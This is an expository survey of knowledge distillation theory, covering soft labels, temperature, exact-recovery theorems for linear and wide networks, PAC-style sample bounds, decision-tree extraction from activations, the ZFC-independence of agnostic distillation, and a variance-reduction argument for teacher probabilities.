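# The theory of knowledge distillation: what is proved, what is only observed, and what a rigorous account would need

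## What is knowledge distillation, and what would a theory of it have to explain?

Knowledge distillation is a machine-learning method for training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Typically the teacher is large, accurate and expensive to run, while the student is a smaller network that has to answer quickly on a phone or serve many users at once. The method is now routine in language modelling. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists the Gemma, Gemini, Minitron and AFM model families as cases where distillation produced more capable models than ordinary training, but also cites a 2024 report of the opposite result.

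Why distillation works is much less clear. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, wrote that the mathematical principles behind its success had "largely remained a mystery", and *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) still describes a rigorous theory of when and why it helps as work in progress. This is partly because "it works" can refer to several different results, and an explanation of one may not explain another.

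### From scores to soft labels

Take a network that sorts photographs into classes. For each photograph it computes one number per class, a score (the technical word is logit), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the teacher's scores for $K$ classes are $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(v_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(v_j/T)}$$

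The number $T$ is the temperature. Ordinary classifiers use $T = 1$, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image of a BMW, which a good classifier will rarely mistake for a garbage truck and far more rarely for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores for the image are 8 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot (made-up numbers).

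| Class | Score | Hard label | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 1 | 0.9817 | 0.665 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

A hard label gives only the correct class, while a soft label gives every class a probability and so also ranks the wrong ones. At temperature 1 the garbage truck is about 55 times as probable as the carrot, but at temperature 4 it is only 2.7 times as probable. Raising the temperature changes how much the wrong classes count during training, but it adds no information, since anyone who has the probabilities at temperature 1 can compute those at temperature 4. Researchers dispute whether the student gains anything from the wrong classes' probabilities. The information these are supposed to contain is usually called dark knowledge, as in the title of a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and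 Dean, *Dark knowledge*.

### The loss

To distil a model, a developer picks a transfer set, which is a collection of inputs, and runs the teacher on each of them. The inputs can come from the teacher's own training data or from a fresh supply that nobody has labelled. Gradient descent then adjusts the student's parameters, in many small steps, to reduce a loss with two parts. Write $q^{(T)}$ for the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $y$ for the hard label and $H(a,b) = -\sum_k a_k \log b_k$ for the cross-entropy between two distributions. The loss on one input is

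$$L = \lambda\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary label training, and $\lambda = 1$ gives pure distillation, which needs no hard labels. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

The factor $T^2$ keeps the gradient of the soft term from shrinking as the temperature rises. Before the factor is applied, the gradient with respect to the student's score $z_k$ is $(q_k^{(T)} - p_k^{(T)})/T$. At high temperature, and with both sets of scores centred on zero, this is roughly $(z_k - v_k)/(KT^2)$. Without the factor, every change of $T$ would therefore also shift the balance between the two terms. The same approximation shows that, in the high-temperature limit, distillation amounts to least-squares regression on the teacher's scores.

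Temperature changes how strongly the soft term corrects the student. Suppose the student scores the BMW photograph 8 for car, 0 for truck and 4 for carrot, so it has the car right but has swapped the other two. The soft term pushes the truck's score up and the carrot's down, whereas a hard label would push both down. At temperature 1 the gradient on each of these scores has a magnitude of about 0.018. At temperature 4, with the factor $T^2$ included, it is about 0.62, some 35 times as large.

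Theory gives little guidance on how to set the temperature or the weight on the hard labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard labels than on the teacher's outputs. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tuned the temperature separately for each dataset. For language models, Busbridge and colleagues found that temperature 1 produced the best students, and that dropping the hard labels did about as well as the best mixture.

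Many papers write the soft term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The measure is not symmetric, so there are two versions. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Reverse KL averages over the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

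The cross-entropy $H(p,q)$ equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so minimising the standard loss also minimises forward KL. Forward and reverse KL are each zero exactly when the two distributions agree, but they differ when the student cannot match the teacher. Forward KL is large where the student gives almost no probability to a class that is likely under the teacher, whereas reverse KL is large where the student puts probability on a class that has almost none under the teacher. In a language model, the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the teacher supplies a distribution over them for each position in the text.

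### Where the method came from

The idea of knowledge distillation predates the term. Around 2006, the best classifiers were often ensembles, which pool the predictions of hundreds or thousands of models. In *Model compression* (2006), Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil pointed out that such ensembles took too much storage and time for search engines, hand-held computers or hearing aids. They passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, collected its scores and trained one small neural network to reproduce them, testing the method on eight two-class problems. According to *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* (2021), the small network performed about as well as the ensemble, was a thousand times smaller and faster, and clearly outperformed the best single model in the ensemble.

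Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), applied the method to deep networks. On the TIMIT speech benchmark, a network with a single layer of 8,000 non-linear units had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on labels. A network of about the same size had an error rate of 21.6% when trained on the same recordings with the scores of nine deep networks instead of the labels. The nine deep networks together had an error rate of 18.5%.

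Hinton and colleagues added the temperature and called the procedure distillation. Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained only on the labels, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. Distillation closed about nine tenths of the gap. However, the 146 errors are a weak baseline, because the small network had no regularisation, while the large one had dropout (randomly switching off units during training), limits on its weights and randomly shifted images. Any decent regulariser might have produced some of the improvement.

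A second experiment used an acoustic model with 85 million parameters, a version of the one behind Android voice search. Trained on labels for about 2,000 hours of speech, it classified 58.9% of short sound frames correctly. Trained on 3% of that data, it overfitted badly and reached only 44.5%, even with early stopping. When the same network learned from soft labels for the same 3%, it reached 57.0% without early stopping. However, the teacher had trained on the full dataset, so the soft labels could carry information from the other 97%.

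### Four effects, four baselines

These results illustrate different things, and the rest of the subject is hard to follow without separating them.

Compression means that a student performs nearly as well as a larger teacher. For example, the MNIST student made 74 errors and its teacher made 67 on the same test data. Closeness alone doesn't show that distillation helped, because on an easy task a small model may get just as close by learning from labels.

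A gain can be credited to distillation only if the student beats a label-trained model with the same architecture, data, training length and tuning effort. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained pairs of students that differed only in the source of supervision. In one set of tests, the teacher had already been trained on a much larger image collection. They tuned the training settings for the label-trained student and reused them for the distilled one, so that any bias would work against distillation. The distilled student won on five of six datasets. It lost on the largest, which had 75,750 food photographs, scoring 75.1% to the label-trained student's 81.8%.

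Sometimes the student ends up more accurate than its teacher, which is a stranger result. The 2006 network did not show this, because it beat the best single member of the ensemble but its teacher was the whole ensemble. The clearest cases come from self-distillation, where teacher and student share an architecture. The teacher is then the same kind of model as the student, trained on labels, so it serves as the baseline for both the gain over the teacher and the gain over training on labels. The baseline's accuracy should be averaged over several random starts because the gains are small. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite earlier gains of 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

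The last effect is efficiency, meaning that the student reaches a given accuracy with fewer examples or in less time. Measuring it requires comparing the student with a curve that shows how label training improves with more data or more steps, rather than with a single label-trained model. The choice between counting data and counting steps matters a good deal. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, distilled students needed roughly a third of the data for the same performance. But when the researchers counted arithmetic operations for small language models, including those used to run the teacher, distillation required more operations than label training in two of three teacher–student pairings.

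Distillation can be more efficient than training on labels without having a lasting advantage. Busbridge and colleagues trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and concluded that distillation cannot reach a lower loss than training on labels once both have enough data or computation. Below a threshold that grows with the student's size, distillation reaches a lower loss with the same data or computation, provided the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer must train a teacher for only one student, training the student on labels is a better use of the computation.

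Phuong and Lampert prove that in a simple linear setting, with enough examples, the student recovers the teacher's parameters exactly. This explains compression very well, but it rules out a gain over the teacher in that setting, because an exact copy makes the same mistakes. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove that in certain simple models distillation and label training lead to the same final student, but distillation gets there faster. If real networks behaved the same way, any advantage over labels would disappear with enough training. A full theory would have to explain when each of the four effects appears and how large it is.

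### Theorems, regularities and working principles

Claims about distillation also differ in how well anyone has established them, and three standings are enough to sort them.

A theorem is guaranteed to hold only where its assumptions do. Xie and colleagues prove their first theorem for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They assume that the teacher has already found the best possible parameters using all the input features, and that the student sees only some of those features. They also assume that the loss is smooth and, near its minimum, strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss surface does not have this shape, so the theorem does not cover GPT-2, the language model on which they went on to test their prediction. In those tests, a distilled student reached a given loss in fewer steps than a label-trained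 one on every portion of the text they tried. This is good evidence for the prediction, but not a proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends recording what each theory controls, what it assumes and what it leaves out, though summaries of distillation theory tend to omit the last of these.

A regularity is a pattern that controlled experiments confirm across several settings, whether or not anyone has derived it. One example is the data efficiency of distillation, which Lanzillotta and colleagues measured. Distillation's advantage over training on labels was largest when the student had between 5% and 30% of the teacher's data. It peaked at about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 25 on CIFAR-100 and 15 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and language models showed a similar pattern. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in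 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm also began as empirical regularities and were explained later. For someone about to train a model, a well-tested regularity may be more useful than a theorem whose assumptions are far from practice, but it may not hold outside the range of the experiments.

A working principle is a general claim that practitioners rely on without a proof that covers their case, and often without a controlled test. Hinton and colleagues justified distillation with the principle that if a large model generalises well, a small model trained to generalise in the same way will typically do much better than one trained on the same data in the normal way. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse, contrary to what this sensible principle suggests.

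## How many examples does a student need to copy its teacher?

Compression is the easiest of the four effects to analyse, because the student only has to reproduce the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. Phuong and Lampert gave the first quantitative account of how fast this happens. They studied classifiers so simple that the student can copy its teacher exactly. Later work covers very wide networks and arbitrary pairs of model classes, under further assumptions.

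### A linear teacher and a linear student

In this setting, an input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and there are two classes, 0 and 1. The teacher has a fixed weight vector $w_*$ and predicts class 1 when the score $w_*^\top x$ is at least zero. Its soft label for $x$ is $\sigma(w_*^\top x)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the two-class version of softmax. The student is a linear classifier of the same form with weights $w$. It starts at $w = 0$ and minimises the cross-entropy with the soft labels by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited time.

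In two dimensions, a teacher with weights $(2, 1)$ gives the training inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ scores of 2 and 1, so its soft labels are 0.881 and 0.731. A student that matches both labels must have the same weights as the teacher. Its score on $(1, 0)$ is its first weight, which must equal 2 to give 0.881, and its score on $(0, 1)$ is its second weight, which must equal 1 to give 0.731.

The hard labels for the same inputs are both 1, which requires only that both weights be positive, so $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,50)$ all fit. The cross-entropy has no minimum here, since it keeps falling as the weights grow. It is also symmetric in the two weights, so if the student's weights start at zero, they stay equal and grow in the direction $(1,1)$, which is 18.4 degrees from the teacher's. On the input $(1, -1.5)$ the teacher's score is 0.5 and the student's is negative, so they give it different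 labels. If inputs point in all directions equally often, this happens on about 10% of them, however long training continues.

Phuong and Lampert's first theorem covers the general case. Write $X$ for the matrix whose columns are the $n$ training inputs, which come independently from a distribution with a density. With probability one, the student's weights converge to

$$\hat w = \begin{cases} w_*, & n \ge d \\ X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_*, & n < d \end{cases}$$

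With at least as many examples as dimensions, the student recovers the teacher exactly. With fewer, its weights end at the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the training inputs (the set of all their weighted sums). If the example above had only the input $(1,0)$, the student's weights would end at $(2,0)$.

The proof starts from the gradient of the loss,

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - \sigma(w_*^\top x_i)\big)\, x_i$$

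This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so a student that starts at zero never leaves their span. The loss reaches its minimum only where $w^\top x_i = w_*^\top x_i$ for every $i$, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. These are $n$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. When $n \ge d$, the inputs almost surely span the whole space and $w_*$ is the only solution. When $n < d$, there are infinitely many solutions, but the only one in the span is the projection of $w_*$ onto it.

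It remains to show that gradient flow converges to $\hat w$. Phuong and Lampert prove that the loss is strongly convex along directions in the span, over the region the student can reach. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$ for some $c > 0$, and the squared distance to $\hat w$ is at most a constant times the loss. The rate $c$ can be tiny when the inputs are close to linearly dependent, so the theorem gives the number of examples needed but no useful limit on training time.

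A second theorem covers deep linear networks, whose weight vector is a product of several matrices. These networks represent the same functions as a single layer but follow a different path during training. If the starting weights are small and balanced across layers, and the starting loss is lower than the loss at zero weights, the student again recovers $w_*$ when $n \ge d$. With fewer examples, it ends arbitrarily close to the projection if the starting weights are small enough.

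### Fewer examples than dimensions

Phuong and Lampert measure the student by its transfer risk, the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a new input. This is zero once $n \ge d$. For smaller $n$ they bound it using the angles between the inputs and the teacher's weight vector. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that this angle, ignoring sign, is at least $\theta$. Then for any $\beta$ between 0 and 90 degrees,

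$$\mathbb{E}[R] \le p(\beta) + p(90^\circ - \beta)^n$$

To see why, call a test input easy if its angle to the teacher is less than $\beta$, and a training input good if its angle to the teacher is less than $90^\circ - \beta$. Adding training inputs never increases the angle between student and teacher, because the student is the teacher's projection onto the span of those inputs. One good training input is therefore enough to bring the student within $90^\circ - \beta$ of the teacher, and the two then classify every easy test input the same way. They can disagree only if the test input is not easy, which has probability $p(\beta)$, or if none of the $n$ training inputs is good, which has probability $p(90^\circ - \beta)^n$.

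If the angles are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, the best choice of $\beta$ gives a bound of 19% for 20 examples and 5.5% for 100, whether the inputs have a thousand dimensions or a million. If an empty wedge separates the classes, so that no input comes near the decision boundary, the bound shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

High-dimensional data can be much less favourable. Suppose inputs have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates. About 97% of inputs then lie within four degrees of perpendicular to the teacher's weights, and practically none lie within 45 degrees of the weights. Since either $\beta$ or $90^\circ - \beta$ is at most 45 degrees, one of the bound's two terms is practically 1, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the risk. The projection formula still gives the risk directly. The student disagrees with the teacher on about 45% of inputs after 20 examples, 25% after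 500, 10% after 900 and none after 1,000.

Phuong and Lampert attribute the success of linear distillation to three factors, one of which is the data geometry, or how closely the inputs align with the teacher. With 1,000 dimensions and 20 examples, they found that the risk fell steadily as this alignment increased.

Another factor is optimization bias. When $n < d$, many weight vectors fit the soft labels perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero happens to find a good one. To test this, they distilled a classifier for handwritten zeros and ones from 100 examples with 784 pixels each. They then added random vectors perpendicular to all the training inputs to the student's weights. The altered students still fitted every soft label, but the larger the added vector, the more they disagreed with the teacher.

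The last factor is monotonicity, meaning that an extra soft-labelled example can never increase the angle between student and teacher, which is not true of hard labels. In simulations, the learners for which an extra example more often reduced the angle also had lower risk, though Phuong and Lampert note that this is only a correlation. Their abstract claims that more data always reduces the risk, but the lemma they prove concerns the angle. A smaller angle guarantees a lower risk when inputs point in all directions equally often. With other distributions, a student at a smaller angle can disagree with the teacher more often if the inputs cluster where the student is wrong.

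### What exact recovery leaves open

The transfer risk measures how often the student disagrees with the teacher, so it only loosely constrains the student's accuracy. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of inputs and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student's error rate can be anywhere from 5% to 15%, depending on how many of the disagreements fall on the teacher's mistakes.

The theorem also requires a student that can represent the teacher exactly. If the teacher is a deep network and the student is linear, the equations $w^\top x_i = v_i$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's score, usually have no solution once $n > d$. Compression in practice is more like this case, because the student is smaller than the teacher.

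The theorem also does not prove that hard labels are worse in general. Phuong and Lampert contrast their bound with standard bounds for hard labels, which usually become informative only when $n$ is much larger than $d$. But those are upper bounds, and an upper bound may be weak only because its proof is weak. Showing a real gap requires a lower bound for hard labels. Zhao and Zhu (2023) prove one for a different simple model in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*. There are $S$ possible inputs and $A$ possible labels, and the student is a table with one row of probabilities for each input. The error is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, averaged over inputs.

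| What the student receives for each example | Best achievable worst-case error, up to constants and logarithms | With S = 100, A = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One label drawn from the teacher's probabilities | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ | 0.32 |
| The drawn label and its probability | $SA/n$ | 0.1 |
| The probabilities of all labels | $S/n$ | 0.0001 |

A full soft label gives the student the teacher's exact probabilities for an input, so the only remaining error comes from inputs the student has not seen. If labels are instead sampled from those probabilities, the student has to estimate each probability by counting how often each label appears.

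In the intermediate case, Zhao and Zhu prove that the obvious method of weighting each example's cross-entropy by the probability that the teacher reported makes the student converge to the teacher's probabilities squared and rescaled, rather than to the probabilities themselves. A teacher that gives two labels 80% and 20% would produce a student that gives them 94% and 6%, even with unlimited data. A squared-error loss on the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this problem.

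There is therefore a gap between hard and soft labels in this model, but the model leaves out generalisation. Learning about one input doesn't help the student with any other, whereas a linear student can generalise from $d$ inputs to all of them. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured much smaller savings in data on real networks than exact recovery would suggest.

### Very wide networks

Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, carried the linear analysis over to neural networks that are extremely wide. The weights of such a network barely move from their random starting values $w_0$ during training, so its output is approximately

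$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + (w - w_0)^\top \phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. The network is then a linear model whose inputs are the fixed random features $\phi(x)$. As before, the change in the student's weights is a projection of the ideal change onto the span of the training data, now measured in features. But there are as many features as weights, typically far more than there are examples, so the student stays in the regime where $n < d$ and exact recovery is out of reach.

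Phuong and Lampert's risk bound is useless in this regime. Ji and Zhu show that for networks with ReLU units, a common type, almost every feature vector is nearly perpendicular to the ideal weight change, as in the Gaussian example. Their own bound is $R_n \le p(90^\circ - \alpha_n)$, where $\alpha_n$ is the actual angle between the student and the ideal after $n$ examples. It is tighter because it uses all the training examples together, while the older bound relies on the best single one. However, using it requires measuring or estimating $\alpha_n$. Ji and Zhu extrapolate a rate of convergence from a trend in their experiments, and are not certain it beats the classical $1/\sqrt{n}$.

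In one set of simulations, students trained on soft labels alone approached the teacher faster than students trained on a mixture of soft and hard labels. This is because a hard label flips from 0 to 1 at the class boundary, so mixing it in adds a jump to the function the student has to fit, and a jump takes more examples to fit than a smooth curve.

This holds when the teacher is always right. If the teacher makes mistakes, hard labels can correct them. At temperature 1, with weight $\lambda$ on the soft labels, a student that fits its training data gives the correct class a probability of $\lambda$ times the teacher's probability plus $1-\lambda$. This is at least $1-\lambda$ however wrong the teacher is, so with $\lambda$ below one half the student gets every training example right. Adding hard labels can therefore correct the teacher's mistakes, but it reduces data efficiency. Pure soft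 labels were not the best choice in a test on CIFAR-10, where the teacher had an error rate of 6.97% and the student architecture reached 10.48% when trained on hard labels alone.

Many researchers consider it central to deep learning that a network develops its own features during training, and the assumption of fixed features rules this out. In sparse parity, a standard example, the label indicates whether an odd number of ones appears among $k$ particular bits of a long input, and the student has to find out which bits matter. For this task, *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) gives a lower bound on the examples needed for ordinary one-shot distillation and shows that a staged scheme needs fewer. In the first stage, the student learns from the teacher's first layer which bits are relevant. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how a developer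 uses the teacher, which a theory with fixed features cannot capture.

There is some evidence that exact recovery also happens outside linear models. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random data, which has no pattern to generalise, so the teachers could only memorise it. They then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for part of the data. The students did better than chance on the rest of the memorised data, and in some cases got all of it right. With enough soft labels, a student matched the teacher on every possible input. The result depended strongly on the temperature, but held across several architectures and network sizes. No theorem yet gives the number of soft labels such a network needs.

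### Distillation with access to the teacher's weights

The results above concern students that train on the teacher's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies what any algorithm could achieve if it could also inspect the teacher's internals. Its framework adapts PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct"), the standard formal model of learning from examples, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

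Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of possible teachers and $\mathcal{G}$ the class of allowed students. A distillation algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ inputs from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, together with a complete description of the teacher $f$, such as its weights. It $(\epsilon, \delta)$-distils $\mathcal{F}$ into $\mathcal{G}$ if its output $g = \mathcal{A}(S, f)$ is a student in $\mathcal{G}$ and, for every distribution and every teacher in $\mathcal{F}$,

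$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D}^n}\Big[\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \epsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

In ordinary PAC-learning, the algorithm sees only the labels $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$. Here it can compute labels itself, so the sample adds only information about which inputs are common. This makes Phuong and Lampert's problem trivial, since the algorithm can copy the teacher's weights without any examples. The definition becomes interesting when the student and teacher are different kinds of model.

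Boix-Adserà's main result on data covers perfect distillation, where some algorithm can reach any accuracy $\epsilon$ and any confidence $1-\delta$ above zero with enough examples. If the set of possible inputs is countable, then

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil$$

examples are enough. To disagree with the teacher on at most 1% of inputs, with 95% confidence, an algorithm needs 300 examples, whether the student has a thousand parameters or a billion.

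The proof starts by putting all possible inputs in a list. If perfect distillation is possible, then for every $m$ there is a student that agrees with the teacher on the first $m$ inputs. The algorithm draws $n$ examples, finds how far down the list they reach, and outputs a student that agrees with the teacher up to that point. The student's error exceeds $\epsilon$ only if every draw misses a tail of the list whose total probability is greater than $\epsilon$. The chance of that is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is no more than $\delta$. Boix-Adserà also gives a pair of classes for which no algorithm can use fewer examples, apart from a constant factor.

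The theorem assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some student in the class matches the teacher on all of them. Small students usually cannot do this. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, as with images of a fixed size on a computer, the assumption implies that some student matches the teacher everywhere. Boix-Adserà shows that the algorithm then needs no examples. It still has to find that student, and the theorem does not limit how long that takes.

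### Turning a network into a decision tree

For decision trees, Boix-Adserà bounds the computing time as well. A decision tree checks one yes/no variable after another until it reaches an answer. Suppose a neural network with $d$ yes/no inputs has learned to compute a tree with $s$ nodes and depth $r$, and the task is to write down the tree. Researchers conjecture that learning such a tree from random examples takes $d^{\Omega(r)}$ time, which quickly becomes impractical. The problem remains NP-hard in general even if we can query the network on any input.

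The algorithm avoids this problem by using the network's internal activations, a vector $\varphi(x)$ of $m$ numbers. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes meaningful features as linear functions of its activations. For a decision tree, the relevant features are the partial paths from the root, such as "variable 3 is on and variable 7 is off". Each such condition $C$ must have a vector $w_C$, with length at most $\tau$, such that $w_C \cdot \varphi(x)$ equals 1 when $x$ satisfies $C$ and 0 otherwise.

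The search starts with the empty condition and adds one variable at a time. After each step, the algorithm fits a linear probe, a regression from the activations to the condition, and drops the conditions that the probe cannot reproduce. A lemma limits how many conditions can remain, because activations of bounded size cannot encode too many different conditions with short vectors. Dynamic programming then assembles the best tree from the remaining conditions. The running time is polynomial in $d$, $m$, $s$, $\tau$, $1/\epsilon$ and $2^r$, among other quantities, while the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of $d$. If all inputs are equally likely, the factor $2^r$ disappears.

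Boix-Adserà tried a slightly simplified version on networks trained to compute random trees with 100 variables. With the most thorough search settings, it recovered all fifteen trees of depth 2 to 4. At depth 5 it recovered four of five trees and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs. This took about 540,000 probes per tree, out of about 2.5 billion possible conditions. The linear representation hypothesis evidently held well enough in these networks, but they had learned only small trees. Boix-Adserà considers decision trees almost certainly too limited to stand in for a large language model, which memorises a great deal of information.

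*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends the method to graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its state from its neighbours' states. Le and Weber assume that a small decision tree describes the update rule and that the teacher linearly represents simple versions of the whole computation. The number of examples needed is again polynomial, but the bound on computing time is polynomial in $s^N$, where $s$ is the number of nodes in the decision tree and $N$ is the number in the graph. For a 10-node tree and a 20-node graph, $s^N$ is already $10^{20}$. Le and Weber therefore call the method efficient only for graphs of a fixed size, with shallow trees and a constant number of update rounds.

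Only the results for decision trees and graph networks give useful bounds on computing time, while the others bound the number of examples needed. A small transfer set is little help in practice if finding the right student from it takes too long.

### Competing with the best possible student

When no student can match the teacher, an algorithm can still try to come close to the best student available. In agnostic distillation, the algorithm's student must disagree with the teacher at most $\epsilon$ more often than the best student in $\mathcal{G}$ does. This setting is closer to what developers do, but it can take far more data.

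Boix-Adserà proves this with a teacher that answers 0 to every input. The possible inputs come in $m$ pairs, and each student wrongly answers 1 on exactly one input from each pair. There is a student for every combination of choices. The best student errs on the rarer input of each pair, and the algorithm can only find out which input is rarer by sampling. For $\epsilon$ up to 0.01, this takes at least $m/(20{,}000\,\epsilon^2)$ examples. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ that is $m/2$, or a quarter of the number of possible inputs. Knowing the teacher completely doesn't help, because the algorithm doesn't know how often each input occurs.

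The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of models determines how much data agnostic learning from labels needs. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines in the plane. Up to constant factors, $(\mathrm{VC} + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ examples are necessary and sufficient for agnostic learning. The same formula gives an upper limit for distillation, but it can be much too high. For instance, if the student class contains the teacher, distillation needs no examples, however large the VC dimension is.

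Boix-Adserà discards every student that makes all the mistakes some other student makes. The VC dimension of the remaining error patterns gives a tighter upper limit on the number of examples needed, but it can be infinite even in cases where distillation needs none.

Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin then pointed out to Boix-Adserà that no number of this kind can work. Agnostic distillation is equivalent to EMX, a problem that Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues describe in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017). Given a family of sets and a sample from an unknown distribution, the task is to pick a set whose probability is close to the highest in the family. In distillation, each student corresponds to the set of inputs on which it agrees with the teacher.

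In the troublesome case, stated as distillation, the teacher answers 1 for every number between 0 and 1, and each student answers 1 on some finite set of numbers and 0 elsewhere. The unknown distribution puts all its probability on a countable set of numbers, so some student always matches the teacher as closely as we like. If the inputs were whole numbers, the algorithm could choose the student that answers 1 up to the largest number in its sample, and the formula for perfect distillation would apply. This fails between 0 and 1 because infinitely many numbers lie between 0 and any positive number.

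Ben-David and colleagues reduce the question to a game. Alice holds a finite set of numbers and sends Bob some of them. Bob has to reply with a finite set that contains all of Alice's numbers. With whole numbers, Alice only needs to send the largest. With numbers between 0 and 1, a fixed limit on how many she sends is possible only if the set of real numbers is smaller than the infinite size $\aleph_\omega$. ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can neither prove nor refute this, so they cannot settle whether any finite number of examples is enough for the distillation problem either.

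This rules out characterizing EMX learnability by anything like the VC dimension. To show that a class has a VC dimension of at least three, it is enough to find three inputs and eight models that label them in all eight possible ways. The result of such a finite check doesn't depend on how large the infinity of real numbers is, but the learnability of the class above does. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) explains how the argument extends from EMX to general learning settings. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) proves a similar independence result for a class with a VC dimension of only two, and lists others for bandit learning and for classification with many classes.

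Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their example may never arise in practical machine learning, and on a real computer the set of possible inputs is finite. Their result rules out a single finite formula that covers every pair of teacher and student classes, but researchers could still find exact answers for particular classes.

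## Do a teacher's probabilities help because they are less noisy than labels?

*Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proposes a statistical reason why a teacher's outputs should be better targets than the labels, something exact copying does not explain. A hard label is a single random draw from the true class probabilities, while a good teacher estimates the probabilities themselves, so its soft labels are less noisy. Later work applied the same idea to the noise in gradient descent to derive theorems about how quickly a student trains.

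### A label is one random draw

Suppose that, of all the blurred photographs that look like a particular one, 70% show a wolf and 30% a dog. The true class probabilities for that photograph are then 0.7 and 0.3, but a training set usually contains only one label for it. Write $p^*(x)$ for the true probabilities at an input $x$, and $\ell(f(x))$ for the list of losses that a student $f$ would have under each possible label. The aim of training is a low expected loss on new inputs,

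$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p^*(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\big]$$

Label training estimates this from $N$ examples, using the one label that came up for each input in place of $p^*(x)$. A student with access to the true probabilities could use those instead. Both estimates are right on average, but Menon and colleagues prove that for any fixed student, the true probabilities never give the higher variance over random training sets. The loss varies partly because inputs differ and partly because the same input could have received a different label. The true probabilities remove the second part, which is

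$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell(y, f(x)) \mid x)\big]$$

If a student gives "wolf" a probability of 0.6, its loss on the photograph is 0.51 when the label is "wolf" and 0.92 when it is "dog". With the true probabilities, the loss is always 0.63. When labels are never ambiguous, the label and the true probabilities give the same loss, so this argument predicts little benefit from a teacher's probabilities on data with clear-cut classes.

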